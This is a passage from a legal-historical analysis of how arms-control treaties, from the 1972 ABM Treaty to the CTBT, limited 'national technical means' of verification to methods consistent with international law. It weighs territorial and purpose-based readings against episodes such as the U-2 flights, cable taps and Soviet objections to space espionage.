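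The Soviet position was consistent over several years. In a similar debate in 1954, the Soviet representative had called it "absurd" to suggest that he was defending a right to shoot down aircraft over the high seas. In February 1961, a French fighter fired warning shots near a Soviet transport plane about eighty miles off Algeria. The plane was carrying Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, who signed the ABM Treaty eleven years later. In its protest, the Soviet Union appealed to the "generally accepted norms of international law" that allow free flight over the high seas. That phrase, at least in translation, is very close to the wording of the condition, and Moscow was using it for a rule about location.

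This shows only that the Soviet government did not object on legal grounds when it had the chance, not that it accepted a right to spy from the high seas. Still, *Some Legal Implications* found no case of the Soviet Union protesting on legal grounds against observation by aircraft over the high seas. The territorial reading is therefore consistent with what both governments said and did about aircraft that stayed in international airspace. Such an aircraft was also entitled to protection under paragraph 2 if it collected the signals of a missile that the treaty limited.

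This view is harder to apply near the coast. In 1972 the Soviet Union claimed a territorial sea of twelve nautical miles, while the United States recognized only three. An American aircraft eight miles off the Soviet coast was over the high seas according to Washington and inside Soviet airspace according to Moscow. No width was generally recognized, so the condition could not settle which was right. The RB-47 dispute did not raise this problem because, if the American figures were true, the aircraft was well outside both limits.

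### Spies on the ground

The word "technical" already excludes human spies from Article XII, so they are not an example of what the condition excluded, even though an agent who crosses a border on a forged passport enters the other state's territory just as a U-2 does.

If the word "technical", rather than the international-law condition, excluded human agents, then the treaty neither protected nor prohibited them. The Soviet Union could arrest an American agent without breaking its promise of non-interference, and the United States did not break the ABM Treaty by sending him. An advocate of the territorial reading then can't use the common knowledge that spies were outside the treaty as evidence that the condition excluded devices that entered the other state's territory.

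If it was the condition that excluded agents, then agents were national technical means that a state was using unlawfully. That would support the territorial reading by showing a shared understanding that secret entry was forbidden. But each government would then have broken Article XII whenever it asked an agent about the other's missile defences. Both kept running agents after 1972, and it is hard to believe that either thought this violated an arms control treaty. The first answer is therefore better, although it gives the territorial reading less support.

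Whether sending an agent breaks general international law is a separate question, and lawyers disagree about it. In 1963 Quincy Wright, the American international lawyer who had analysed the U-2 incident, argued that any penetration of a state's territory by another state's agents, in violation of local law, breaches the duty to respect territorial integrity. A 1928 arbitrator's definition of sovereignty, which Fedele quotes, supports Wright's argument. It gives each state the right to exercise the functions of a state in its own territory and to exclude all other states from doing so. An intelligence officer on a mission is arguably carrying out a function of his state in another state's territory.

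CIA's *The Use of Classical Espionage, Electronic Surveillance and Covert Action* (1975), a paper from the agency's own lawyers, quotes Wright to rebut him. It argues that the rules against intervention mostly concern force or attacks on a state's "personality", whereas espionage merely gains information. This answers a claim about intervention, but Wright's claim was about territory, and an agent who enters a state only to gather information has still entered its territory. The paper's better argument is from custom, since states have always spied on one another and did not stop when they signed treaties that might seem to forbid it.

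Chesterman explains why neither side has won. Almost all states spy and almost all denounce spying, so their conduct and their statements suggest different rules. He adds that a state that prosecutes a spy under its own law is not necessarily alleging a breach of international law, and may only want to discourage spying. Likewise, Powers's conviction for espionage does not necessarily show that the Soviet Union considered spying a breach of international law. Its complaint against the United States was about the crossing of its frontier.

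The rule is weaker for people than for aircraft. No treaty bars a state from sending a person across a border as the Chicago Convention bars it from sending a military plane, and many agents enter on valid visas. Ingrid Delupis, whom Chesterman cites, argued that an agent's presence alone makes peacetime espionage unlawful, even without trespass. But the question is disputed, and "generally recognized" suggests wider agreement than one scholar's opinion.

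Suppose an agent buries a small radio receiver beside a Soviet missile-defence site and leaves. The receiver belongs to his state, collects data by itself and checks compliance with the treaty, so the word "technical" does not exclude it. Only the international-law condition could. On the territorial reading, the condition does exclude the receiver, because it is on Soviet land without Soviet consent, regardless of who carried it there.

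Agents' reports could influence a government's judgement about compliance even without support from Article XII. Paragraph 1 requires each party to use national technical means, but it does not forbid a party to believe what it learns in other ways. If an engineer reported that a radar near Moscow could guide interceptors, American analysts could check by directing a satellite at the radar. Complaining to Moscow would be harder. Perry pointed out that a government has to disclose what it knows if it wants the other side to stop a violation, and that doing so can expose the source. A satellite photograph is usually easier to disclose than a spy's report, because disclosing the report could get the spy killed.

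### Stations abroad and antennas on the roof

The guidance that the Department of the Air Force summarized called for telling the NATO allies that national means referred "primarily" to satellites. The United States understood the term to cover also the listening stations in third countries that recorded Soviet missile tests.

The territorial reading clearly allows these stations. Each one stands in a country that has agreed to host it, and the radio signals cross the Soviet border by themselves. Under this reading, a collector needs consent only from the state it enters. Using an airfield in Pakistan therefore did not make the flight over Sverdlovsk lawful, but a listening post that stays in its host country needs no other state's permission.

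But SIPRI found that Moscow never accepted the stations as legitimate national technical means, which is probably the best evidence that the Soviet government did not hold a purely territorial view. Its refusal could still be consistent with such a view. Soviet negotiators may have objected to the word "national", because a station that depends on a foreign host is not wholly a state's own. They may also have disliked the stations for strategic reasons, since the United States had allies all around the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union had no similar ring of allies around the United States. Moscow had its own listening post in Cuba, which makes it less likely that it regarded listening from a willing host country as unlawful in itself. But if Moscow objected to espionage as such, the territorial reading describes only how the Americans understood the agreement.

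An antenna on an embassy roof raises the opposite problem, since it is inside the territory of the state under observation. An embassy remains part of the host's territory, although the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes it "inviolable", meaning that the host's officials may not enter without consent. The host's agreement to the embassy does not extend to the antenna, and Article 41 of the convention obliges diplomats to respect local law and not to use the premises in ways incompatible with the functions of a mission.

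The CIA lawyers conceded that such provisions seem "at first glance" to prohibit their agency's work, but argued that they don't. Many countries' embassies had long served as bases for electronic surveillance, they wrote, and continued to do so during and after ratification. No government concerned had suggested that the convention changed its own practice. This is a serious argument, because how states apply a treaty is good evidence of what they meant by it. It would be stronger if governments had defended the practice openly instead of mostly hiding it.

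The paper's other argument is much broader. It treats every rule of international law, including every treaty, as subordinate to a state's right of self-preservation, and it treats gathering intelligence as part of that right. If this were correct, the condition in the ABM Treaty would exclude almost nothing. American satellites would also have lost their protection, because the Soviet Union could have claimed that self-preservation required it to blind them, and the duty not to interfere would have had to give way. A government that wanted Article XII to protect its satellites therefore could not safely adopt the CIA's theory.

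An embassy antenna therefore does not fit the State Department's description, because it is inside the other side's territory. Whether it also fails the condition depends on how far custom has weakened Article 41. The better view is that it does fail, because a written duty about the use of premises is more generally recognized than a secret practice of ignoring it. On that view, Soviet officials could jam the antenna without violating the ABM Treaty, but diplomatic law still barred them from going onto the embassy roof to remove it.

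### A tap on the seabed

The American tap on a Soviet cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, between Kamchatka and the Siberian mainland, is known mainly from press reports and popular histories, so its details are less certain than those of the U-2 or the RB-47. In the usual account, American submarines began visiting the cable, a military line on the seabed, in the early 1970s. Divers fitted a recording device around it that picked up the signals without piercing the casing, and later returned to collect the tapes. Even if parts of that account are wrong, the operation it describes is a good test of the territorial reading.

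The device was technical equipment belonging to the state that used it, and in that respect it was as much a national technical means as a satellite, but it was far more intrusive than anything in orbit. A missile's radio signals travel in all directions, and anyone with a good enough receiver may pick them up. Governments send messages by cable partly to prevent this, so a collector who wants to intercept those messages has to go to the other side's equipment and attach something to it.

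On the territorial reading, the result depends on where the tap was, which is uncertain. If it lay within three miles of the coast, both governments would have placed it in Soviet territorial waters. The 1958 convention on the territorial sea gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage, but it requires submarines to travel on the surface and show their flag, and a submerged submarine on its way to a secret tap does neither. The condition would then exclude the operation, along with the other submarine missions in Soviet waters that Harris mentioned. If the tap lay between three and twelve miles from the coast, the answer would depend on whose claim to the sea one accepted.

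If the tap lay farther out, it was under the high seas and entered nobody's territory, so a strict territorial reading would not exclude it. The law of the sea does not obviously prohibit it either. The 1958 convention on the high seas requires states to punish people who wilfully break or injure a submarine cable in a way that could interrupt communications. A device that copies the messages and leaves the cable working does not seem to do that.

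Many people will find this result hard to accept, because the same messages would be off limits on one stretch of the cable and open to anyone on the next, even though the device, the secrecy and the loss to the Soviet Union were identical. But advocates of the territorial reading welcomed an equally arbitrary-looking result for the U-2 and GAMBIT. If location matters for cameras, it is not clear why it should not also matter for cable taps.

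An advocate of this view could extend the ban from the other state's territory to its equipment, wherever that is. International law has a similar rule for warships, which no foreign state may board on the high seas, but a cable does not clearly have the same immunity. A ban on touching the other state's equipment is also a different rule from a ban on entering its territory. The U-2 broke only the territorial rule, since it touched nothing on the ground. The equipment rule would therefore need separate support, and there is none in the record of 1972.

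The non-interference duty supports this view better. If the tap was a lawful national technical means and verified the treaty, paragraph 2 forbade the Soviet Union to interfere with it. A Soviet repair crew that found a foreign recorder clamped to its cable would have had to leave it there. It is very hard to imagine either delegation agreeing to that. The parties promised not to interfere with machines that passed overhead or listened from a distance, and they probably never considered machines attached to their own property.

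This is a good reason to doubt that the treaty protected a cable tap on the high seas, though it does not make such a tap unlawful. The cable's unrelated traffic is a weaker reason, because a satellite's film also records much that has nothing to do with the treaty.

A computer in an AI laboratory is more like the cable than the silo, because it belongs to the other side and does not broadcast its contents. The territorial reading does not clearly cover network intrusion into that computer, even though the computer, unlike a cable under the high seas, is on the other state's land. The U-2, the submarine and the buried receiver all physically crossed a border, whereas an intruder may reach the computer through a network without leaving his own country. Nobody in 1972 had to decide whether that counts as entry.

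## The Soviet view that espionage is unlawful from any height

On the purpose reading, which appears mainly in Soviet writing, the condition excluded espionage wherever the collector was. A satellite that photographed a missile silo to check a treaty was observing, but one that photographed the same silo so that bombers could find it was spying, which was unlawful even from above the atmosphere. In a case of network intrusion, nobody would need to decide whether the intruder had entered the country whose computer he was reading.

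According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Moscow maintained that espionage, although every state practises it, violates general international law and the UN Charter because it interferes in another state's internal affairs. The American comparison of a satellite to a ship on the high seas does not fully answer this, because a ship's crew would still break the law by shelling the coast, even though the ship has a right to be where it is. Similarly, someone who thinks espionage is wrong in itself can accept that a satellite may pass overhead and still object to its use for spying.

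### Zhukov's case against the camera

In October 1959 Gennady Zhukov, executive secretary of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' commission on space law, told a Moscow symposium that states might well accept a fairly low ceiling on their sovereignty, provided their security did not suffer. A year later, after the U-2 affair and the first successful CORONA flight, he published an article on American "space espionage plans" in the Moscow magazine *International Affairs*. Harris quotes him as finding "absolutely no ground" for the claim that espionage by satellite was lawful under existing rules. Perry quotes a blunter sentence, in which Zhukov called efforts to collect intelligence by satellite "unlawful".

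Zhukov relied on Article 36 of the Chicago Convention, the provision on aerial cameras. This is a better argument than it first appears, because Article 36 applies even to an aircraft that has permission to be there. If an airliner is on an approved route, the country below can still forbid the crew to use a camera. Air law therefore already let a state object to photography even when there was no trespass.

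The argument's extension from aircraft to satellites is weak because no state owns the space where satellites orbit. The Soviet Union was also not yet a party to the convention. Article 36 only permits each state to ban aerial photography, whereas a rule against espionage would ban it for everyone.

Soviet diplomats did not apply Zhukov's principle consistently either, since their complaint about the RB-47 that July had depended on where the aircraft was. The timing of Zhukov's article also suggests that the principle was a matter of convenience. As Harris points out, Soviet lawyers distinguished observation from espionage before the Soviet Union had photographic satellites, so it would have given up nothing under a ban.

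### A clause against space espionage

In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1721, an American draft. It applied international law to outer space and declared space free for all states to explore and use in accordance with that law, but did not address spying. Soviet officials were protesting privately about reconnaissance satellites at the time, and the Soviet Union soon publicly tried to outlaw them. The Russian lawyer Yuri Kolosov (1997) dates the Soviet draft declaration on the use of space to 6 June 1962.

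*Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee* (Hand, 1965) quotes the draft's eighth paragraph, which called satellite collection of intelligence on foreign territory "incompatible with the objectives of mankind". Hand was an air force lawyer who represented the Defense Department in the American delegation. In 1963 the Soviet delegation also proposed that a state that found spying equipment aboard a fallen spacecraft would not return the spacecraft. CORONA's film came down in capsules, so the United States could have lost one that landed in a foreign country.

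The clause shows that the Soviet government, not only its lawyers, wanted a rule against space espionage. It is less clear whether the government thought the rule already existed. "Incompatible with the objectives of mankind" does not mean "unlawful", and a government that believed the law already banned such spying had less need to propose a ban. Soviet lawyers could have answered that states often write down rules that already bind them, as the Chicago Convention did for airspace.

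American officials were less confident in private than their public statements suggested. In the Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy's *Report on Political and Informational Aspects of Satellite Reconnaissance Policy*, which reached President Kennedy in July 1962, they conceded that there was "no settled regime of law" for activities in space. They still thought they had the better case, for three reasons. The UN Charter forbids the use or threat of force, and an unarmed satellite involves neither. Anyone may look into a country from outside its jurisdiction. And no government had objected to photographs taken by astronauts or the Tiros weather satellites.

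The argument from Tiros would not have persuaded Zhukov, because a weather satellite takes pictures but does not spy. The committee admitted that reconnaissance satellites differed in performance. It also doubted that the United States could win wide support at the UN for a declared right to conduct reconnaissance from space, and advised officials to speak of "observation" or "photographic" satellites instead. Those terms were closer to the category that Soviet lawyers were willing to accept.

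By July 1963 relations had improved. Cleveland and Meeker (1963), in *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, told the Secretary of State that the test ban talks and Moscow's quarrel with China made an agreement on space law more likely. The Secretary approved another approach to the Soviets. On 13 December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles, Resolution 1962 (XVIII). The declaration included parts of the American paper and, according to Kolosov, most of the Soviet draft, but it left out the Soviet clause on espionage.

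According to Hand, the Soviet Union and its allies kept making the same claim, but now based it on the resolution's general principles that states should use space for the benefit of all mankind and act there in accordance with international law. At a meeting in Geneva in March 1964, they agreed with the United States that disarmament talks were the better place to discuss military uses of space, but made clear that they were "unalterably opposed" to espionage from space.

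In 1964 the Soviet delegation presented a new draft on rescuing astronauts and returning spacecraft. The draft required a state to return a spacecraft only if the launch had been "in accordance with" the 1963 declaration. When the Americans objected in the autumn of 1965, the Hungarian delegate replied that an astronaut on a non-peaceful mission was no better than a soldier or a spy.

Hand noticed that the new wording could have the same effect as the abandoned clause. Accepting it meant conceding that some space flights were unlawful, and the Soviet Union had already said which flights it considered unlawful. But objecting to the wording put the United States in the position of being "against discouraging sin", because the country seemed to be admitting that its satellites could not meet the standard. Some State Department officials wanted to accept the phrase and rely on their own interpretation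 of it. Hand thought this unwise because an agreement "is not an agreement" if the parties understand its words differently.

The final rescue agreement of 1968 left out the Soviet phrase. A related idea survived in the Liability Convention, which opened for signature in March 1972. Under that convention, a state whose space activity broke international law cannot avoid paying for the resulting damage by blaming the victim.

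Two months later the ABM Treaty protected satellites only if they operated lawfully, which was very close to the arrangement Hand had warned against. Perry, who wrote the second part of Harris's study, states there that the United States first proposed non-interference and that the international-law qualifier "was of Soviet origin". His paper of the following year applies the same phrase to a different qualifier, the word "technical", so he may have confused the two. If he did not confuse them, Moscow agreed to leave American satellites alone only after adding the kind of reservation its diplomats had been seeking since 1964.

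### The apparent retreat

In July 1963, according to Harris, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told C. L. Sulzberger of *The New York Times* that satellites could be used for disarmament inspection. According to Perry, Khrushchev told Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, the same month that satellite observation should replace on-site inspection under a nuclear test ban. Both accounts are second-hand, and it is unclear whether they describe one conversation or two.

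SIPRI concluded that the Soviet Union "simply dropped its objection" to satellite photography in 1963 and never officially explained why. SIPRI thought the most likely reason was that Soviet authorities saw how useful such satellites would be to them, including for watching third countries. Washington probably also helped by staying officially silent instead of boasting about its satellites, so Moscow did not have to tolerate them publicly.

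Hand's record of the 1964 and 1965 meetings suggests that SIPRI's conclusion is too broad. The Soviet government stopped objecting to satellites as such, but its diplomats kept claiming that espionage from space was unlawful. Khrushchev's suggestion fits that position, since the purpose reading allowed inspection.

Trofimenko's 1974 statement that SALT verification meant "primarily" satellites fits it too, since he was describing "observation" systems and Soviet lawyers contrasted observation with espionage. The retreat was still real in one respect. In 1970 Soviet negotiators gave the U-2 as an example of espionage and contrasted it with observation from space, which would have been a strange contrast to draw if they believed American satellites were spying.

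### Harris's warning

In his 1976 draft, which the US government released in June 2025, Harris warned that most defence analysts had almost forgotten the Soviet legal case against American satellites. He appears to have taken much of his argument from "Observation or Espionage", a November 1974 memorandum by Major W. L. Griego.

Article XII protects a satellite only while it is being used to verify the treaty. The lack of protection at other times would not by itself entitle Moscow to attack the satellite, an act SIPRI compares to firing on a ship in international waters. By also claiming that espionage was unlawful, Moscow could present its action as a response to an American wrong. But the UN Charter does not let a state answer every wrong with force, so the argument would have justified jamming a satellite more easily than destroying it.

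Harris thought the most exposed satellites were those that served nuclear targeting or battlefield commanders. The new KENNEN satellite would deliver pictures almost as soon as it took them, which would make it far more useful in a battle than film capsules that arrived days later. During the Middle East war of October 1973, American satellites had already supplied the positions of Syrian anti-aircraft missiles within two hours.

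Some people believed that SALT had given reconnaissance satellites a "cloak of sanctuary", which they would lose if they were used to help one side in a war. Harris considered this view incomplete. He expected Moscow to act against a satellite that was helping its opponents enough in a war, and to treat the satellite's role in verification as secondary. Because the same satellites did both jobs, an attack over a regional war could also leave the United States unable to check compliance with the treaty.

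The best American photographs showed details as small as half a foot, while American analysts put the best Soviet ones at three feet. He described two ways this advantage might cause trouble in peacetime. Soviet leaders might learn of it and decide that it amounted to espionage. Or other governments might learn of it at the same time and ask Moscow for a response. The Soviet government had tolerated the practice in private, but would then find it much harder to defend in front of its allies.

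The purpose reading has a practical problem that Harris did not solve. A photograph used to count missile silos for a treaty also shows their positions, and military planners may use it years later to choose targets. If that later use makes the photography espionage, nobody could know when the satellite passed overhead whether it was operating lawfully. SIPRI reports that the Soviet Union maintained the distinction between the two missions in principle, though separating them in practice was not feasible. Neither side can apply such a rule to a particular satellite, so it is a poor guide to what both had agreed not to interfere with, though a government that had already decided to interfere could use it as an excuse.

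### Fourteen years without interference

Harris considered the reply that Moscow could no longer call satellite photography unlawful, because long toleration had turned the practice into customary law. American photographic satellites had operated for about fourteen years without interference, and Soviet ones had flown for much of that time.

A practice becomes custom only if states follow it consistently and do so because they believe the law permits or requires it. Harris cites the test of "constant and uniform usage" from the International Court of Justice's 1950 judgment in the *Asylum* case. The Court also required that the usage express a right of one state and a duty of the other. It found no custom in that case, partly because governments had so often acted out of political convenience. In 1969 it added that even habitual conduct is not enough without the accompanying belief about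 the law.

The American side easily meets the first requirement, since both governments regularly launched reconnaissance satellites. On the second, Harris objected that the Soviet Union had never agreed to a rule permitting espionage from space. It might have tolerated the satellites only because it could not easily stop them or because it wanted to fly its own.

International law gives this objection some support, because many lawyers accept that a custom does not bind a state that openly and persistently opposed it while it was forming. One of the first Soviet articles on space law accused the United States of using Discoverer, the public cover name for CORONA, to create "customary norms" that would make reconnaissance satellites lawful. American secrecy also weakened the case for a custom, because a government that will not admit to a practice cannot easily claim that the practice shows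 its belief in a right.

But a state has to keep objecting for its objection to count. Harris conceded that all but one of his quotations were "quite old", and the exception was Trofimenko, who supported verification by satellite. The Soviet statements he cited that explicitly called space espionage illegal came from the early 1960s, and Hand's examples stop in 1965. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was photographing American missile silos from orbit. This makes it hard to believe that Moscow regarded every such photograph as unlawful, though it does not prove that Moscow had changed its mind about the law, since governments often denounce spying while doing it.

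The reply based on custom therefore succeeds for photography from orbit, at least between these two governments, and especially after they signed a treaty under which each was to use the means at its disposal. The reply is weaker for relaying an enemy's positions to a country at war, because that practice was recent in 1974 and Moscow had never been asked to accept it.

The purpose reading of the condition does not depend on custom alone. Article XII refers to "generally recognized" principles, and a method is consistent with those principles unless one of them forbids it. A Soviet lawyer would have cited the ban on interfering in another state's internal affairs, which nearly every government accepts, as the principle that forbids espionage. But the United States and many lawyers denied that gathering information counts as interference, so the condition probably did not exclude satellite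 espionage as such, even if a Soviet negotiator wrote the words to exclude it.

### The argument in reserve

A Soviet writer repeated the legal claim in 1979, after Harris's draft, against satellite monitoring that went beyond the treaty's purpose. SIPRI quotes a later Soviet author who wrote that observation satellites complied with existing international law but that no legal document directly approved their use for monitoring, which SIPRI took as a reservation. These statements show that Soviet lawyers kept the argument available, as Harris had warned, but not that the government meant to act on it.

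One of Harris's predictions was partly tested in 1978, when President Carter publicly admitted that the United States photographed the Soviet Union from space. Moscow did not respond by attacking the satellites, and it signed the SALT II treaty the following year. But Carter did not reveal how detailed the pictures were, so he disclosed less than Harris had feared.

The Soviet Union also went on developing anti-satellite weapons, even after it declared a moratorium on testing them in 1983. This is weak evidence for the warning, because the United States was developing them too and had never doubted that reconnaissance satellites were lawful. By 1985 the American press had carried unconfirmed reports that the Soviet Union was jamming American reconnaissance satellites. If the reports were true, the jamming would be the closest known case to what Harris described, although SIPRI mentions no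 Soviet attempt to justify jamming by calling the satellites spies.

Zhukov himself later called for a stronger rule of "inviolability or immunity" for satellites, citing the threat of terrorism. Zhukov (2002), in *Prevention of the Outer Space Weaponization*, proposed creating the rule by opening Russian-American agreements to other states. Zhukov (2006), in *Legal Status of Double-Uses Satellite Systems*, proposed that the immunity cover every operating satellite, military or civil. Such a rule would be incompatible with the distinction he had drawn in 1960, though he was writing as a scholar rather than for the Russian government.

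Russian officials have since made a threat closer to Harris's battlefield case. In October 2022 the diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a UN committee that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation. He based this on their part in the fighting, not on a rule against espionage, and privately owned satellites probably would not count as "national" technical means.

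## How later treaties reworded the condition

For two decades after 1972, Washington and Moscow copied the condition from one treaty to the next almost unchanged. The first substantive addition came in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which kept the reference to generally recognized principles of international law and added the words "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States".

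If the 1972 wording already protected sovereignty, the 1996 wording was not strictly necessary. But if governments in 1996 thought the earlier wording did not protect it, the territorial reading of the 1972 text loses some support.

### Copied from treaty to treaty

| Treaty | The condition | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Same as 1972 | Apparently in force |
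| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (1976) | Same | Apparently in force |
| SALT II (1979) | Same | Never ratified |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Same | Ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty (1990) | Same | Russia withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it |
| START I (1991) | Same | Expired in December 2009 |
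| CTBT (1996) | Adds respect for sovereignty | Not in force |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | None | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START (2010) | Same | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The Moscow Treaty dropped the condition only because it had no verification provisions at all. According to Krepon, it borrowed them from START I.

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty limited underground explosions for purposes such as digging canals. One subparagraph of Article IV contains the condition on national technical means, and the next requires each party to give the other information and access to explosion sites. Foreign observers could therefore enter Soviet territory, but by invitation and under a separate rule. The INF Treaty and START I added long inspection procedures that specified details such as where inspectors could land. This supports the territorial reading, because governments that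 negotiated entry so carefully are unlikely to have thought that the NTM clause already let them enter without permission.

The 1972 ban on concealment oddly did not specify that the collection being impeded had to be lawful. Article XII of the INF Treaty also fixed this, by banning only concealment from national technical means that complied with the condition, so a party could still hide a missile from unlawful collection. START I returned to the looser 1972 pattern, which suggests that nobody attached much importance to the difference.

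Krepon warned in about 2010 that, without New START, the legal protection of monitoring satellites would depend on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and on two treaties that Moscow might leave, the INF and CFE treaties. New START and the INF and CFE treaties have since lapsed between Russia and the United States. The condition still seems to bind the two countries through the test treaties of the 1970s. But those treaties protect national technical means only for checking compliance with limits on underground explosions, and either side can terminate the Threshold Test Ban Treaty at the end of any five-year term.

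### SALT II and missile telemetry

Article XV of SALT II, as printed in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, repeats the three paragraphs of the 1972 article word for word. The new material is in the agreed statements and common understandings that Carter and Brezhnev signed with the treaty. The National Academies' *Appendix B* prints them beneath the articles they explain.

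One of them deals with telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the engineers testing it during a flight. SALT II limited a missile's launch weight and its throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them). A photograph of a closed silo shows neither, but an analyst who receives the telemetry and can read it may be able to estimate both.

The Second Common Understanding to Article XV lets each party transmit telemetry however it likes, including in encrypted form, but forbids deliberately denying telemetry to the other side when doing so impedes verification of the treaty. The understanding presents this ban as an application of paragraph 3, which forbids concealment that impedes verification by national technical means (NTM). Encrypting telemetry hides nothing from a camera, so it can impede verification by NTM only if receiving a missile's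 radio signals is itself such a means. Both governments must therefore have accepted that intercepted signals counted as NTM.

A parallel understanding protected photography by forbidding shelters over missile silos if they would impede verification. The Soviet Union also promised to give 31 tanker aircraft of a bomber type visible features showing that they could not perform a bomber's mission. The treaty required such features to be verifiable by national technical means.

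The United States collected Soviet telemetry without permission, though Moscow wanted to keep it secret. Both governments treated this collection as compatible with the condition, so the condition can't have excluded every attempt to learn what the other side was hiding. An advocate of the purpose reading could reply that the telemetry rule applies only where the data are needed for verification, and that interception for other purposes remained espionage.

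The rule also fits the territorial reading, because the signals crossed the border by themselves. But it does not specify where the receiver may be, so it left the old argument about listening posts in third countries unresolved. SALT II never entered into force, which limits its weight as law, but it is still good evidence of how the two governments understood the words seven years after first agreeing on them.

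### The argument in Geneva

Governments negotiated the CTBT at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. They agreed to build an International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations that detect the shock waves and radioactive traces of explosions. They disagreed about whether a government could also use its own intelligence, in particular to request an inspection in another country.

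The United States wanted to allow any kind of data. Johnson, a campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, writes in *Unfinished Business* (2009) that American delegates frequently cited the 1991 discovery of Iraq's well-developed nuclear programme as evidence that international monitoring was not enough. They also had the Senate in mind. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), there were hints in Washington that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would refuse to certify the treaty as verifiable unless it clearly allowed them to use NTM.

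China and Pakistan opposed any use of NTM. Both claimed to have been victims of false American intelligence, and the Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, called national means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective". According to the Acronym Institute, they objected mainly because only a few states would have the information, and because accepting one kind of NTM might set a precedent for legitimizing espionage techniques, in which Western countries were ahead.

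China objected to who controlled the satellites, not to satellites as such. It argued for including them in the international system, where every party would have access to the data, but most governments did not want to pay for that. Sha's delegation accepted that states could develop national means for activities "within the scope of their sovereignty", but considered it unacceptable to take advantage of them outside their own jurisdiction. Taken literally, this would exclude an American satellite photograph of China even though the satellite never enters Chinese territory, so the Chinese position went well beyond the territorial reading.

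Russia took a middle position. It would accept national data of the same type as the monitoring system collected, but it wanted to exclude human intelligence and intercepted communications, both of which it called espionage. Its view matters particularly because Russia had inherited the Soviet side of the 1972 bargain.

The Russian line matches neither of the main readings. If a listening post in Norway had overheard Russian officials discussing a secret nuclear test, Russia would have called it espionage, even though the collector had entered nobody's territory and was verifying the treaty. Yet in 1979 Moscow had accepted the interception of telemetry. Perhaps it saw a difference between measurements broadcast by a machine and messages that people send to each other, although telemetry was also meant for a particular audience.

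### How sovereignty entered the text

The Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the negotiations in 1996, decided that NTM should be "acceptable in principle, but not in any unqualified manner". He used the 1972 formula as the qualification in his draft treaty of 28 June. Johnson writes that the formula was "understood to exclude espionage". In 1997 the Acronym Institute, which she co-founded, had attributed this understanding specifically to the Russians. The 1997 account is more believable, because the United States had just spent two years arguing for the widest possible use of intelligence. If that account is right, the two governments once again agreed on wording that they interpreted differently.

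The US government's analysis of the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, attributes the sovereignty phrase to "a number of states", which it does not name, that had reservations about including any NTM provision. China and Pakistan are the most likely candidates, along with India and Iran, which raised similar concerns. Johnson counts only one substantive change to the treaty after 28 June, on the number of votes needed to approve an inspection, so the phrase was probably in the draft by then.

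Some delegations still worried about abuse despite the phrase. Ramaker did not want to reopen the text, so he put a statement on the record. It emphasized that verification would rest on "objective information", keep to the subject of the treaty, and show "full respect for the sovereignty of states parties". The statement mostly repeated the general rules in paragraph 2 of Article IV.

Ramaker's interpretive statement was of the sort that Nixon had told his negotiators to leave out in 1972, but it reassured the states being monitored, whereas the American draft would have reassured those doing the monitoring. It is better evidence than the American memoranda of 1972 because Ramaker, as chairman, made it to all the delegations and included it in his report. According to Johnson, the statement did not fully satisfy the objectors, but they accepted it as the best they were likely to get. China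 then concentrated on inspections and won a requirement that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approve each one. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre, reports that Sha still complained after the vote that the treaty gave national data the same standing as data from the international system.

### Information instead of equipment

The 1972 clause required each party to use its national technical means and regulated how. Article IV(5) of the CTBT instead gives a permission, stating that "no State Party shall be precluded" from using information obtained by such means. The change suited a treaty open to every country, since most have no reconnaissance satellites.

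The CTBT's wording also made the sentence ambiguous. The phrase "in a manner consistent with" international law could apply to obtaining the information or only to using it afterwards. If it applies only to use, a state could steal data and still comply by presenting them properly to the executive council. Paragraph 37, on inspection requests, points to the first interpretation, because its condition plainly describes how a state obtained the information. The American analysis likewise treats paragraph 6, the treaty's non-interference duty, as covering NTM that a state uses lawfully.

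That analysis explains interference more concretely than the treaties do. Under its reading, a party may not "destroy, blind, jam, or otherwise interfere with" another party's lawful national means. But the CTBT leaves the watched state more freedom to hide things than the 1972 ABM Treaty did. Paragraph 6 preserves each state's right to protect sensitive sites and activities unrelated to the treaty, an exception missing from the ABM Treaty, and the CTBT has no equivalent of the earlier ban on deliberate concealment.

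The analysis describes NTM as a broad range of systems, including satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations, and says the list is incomplete. It doesn't mention human agents or intercepted communications. An American official could argue that the open-ended list could include intercepts, while a Russian or Chinese official could argue that the condition excluded them.

### What China and Iran declared

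China signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996 and made a declaration the same day. The English text is in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Alomvattend Kernstopverdrag*. In the declaration's third point, China endorses verification measures consistent with the treaty but "firmly opposes the abuse of verification rights", including "the use of espionage or human intelligence" to infringe its sovereignty and harm its security "in violation of universally recognized principles of international law".

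The declaration treats espionage as a violation of sovereignty, which combines the territorial and purpose readings. It also mentions espionage and human intelligence separately. If the distinction is deliberate, espionage includes something other than human agents, presumably some kind of technical collection. But the declaration does not specify which technical methods, and the two terms may overlap.

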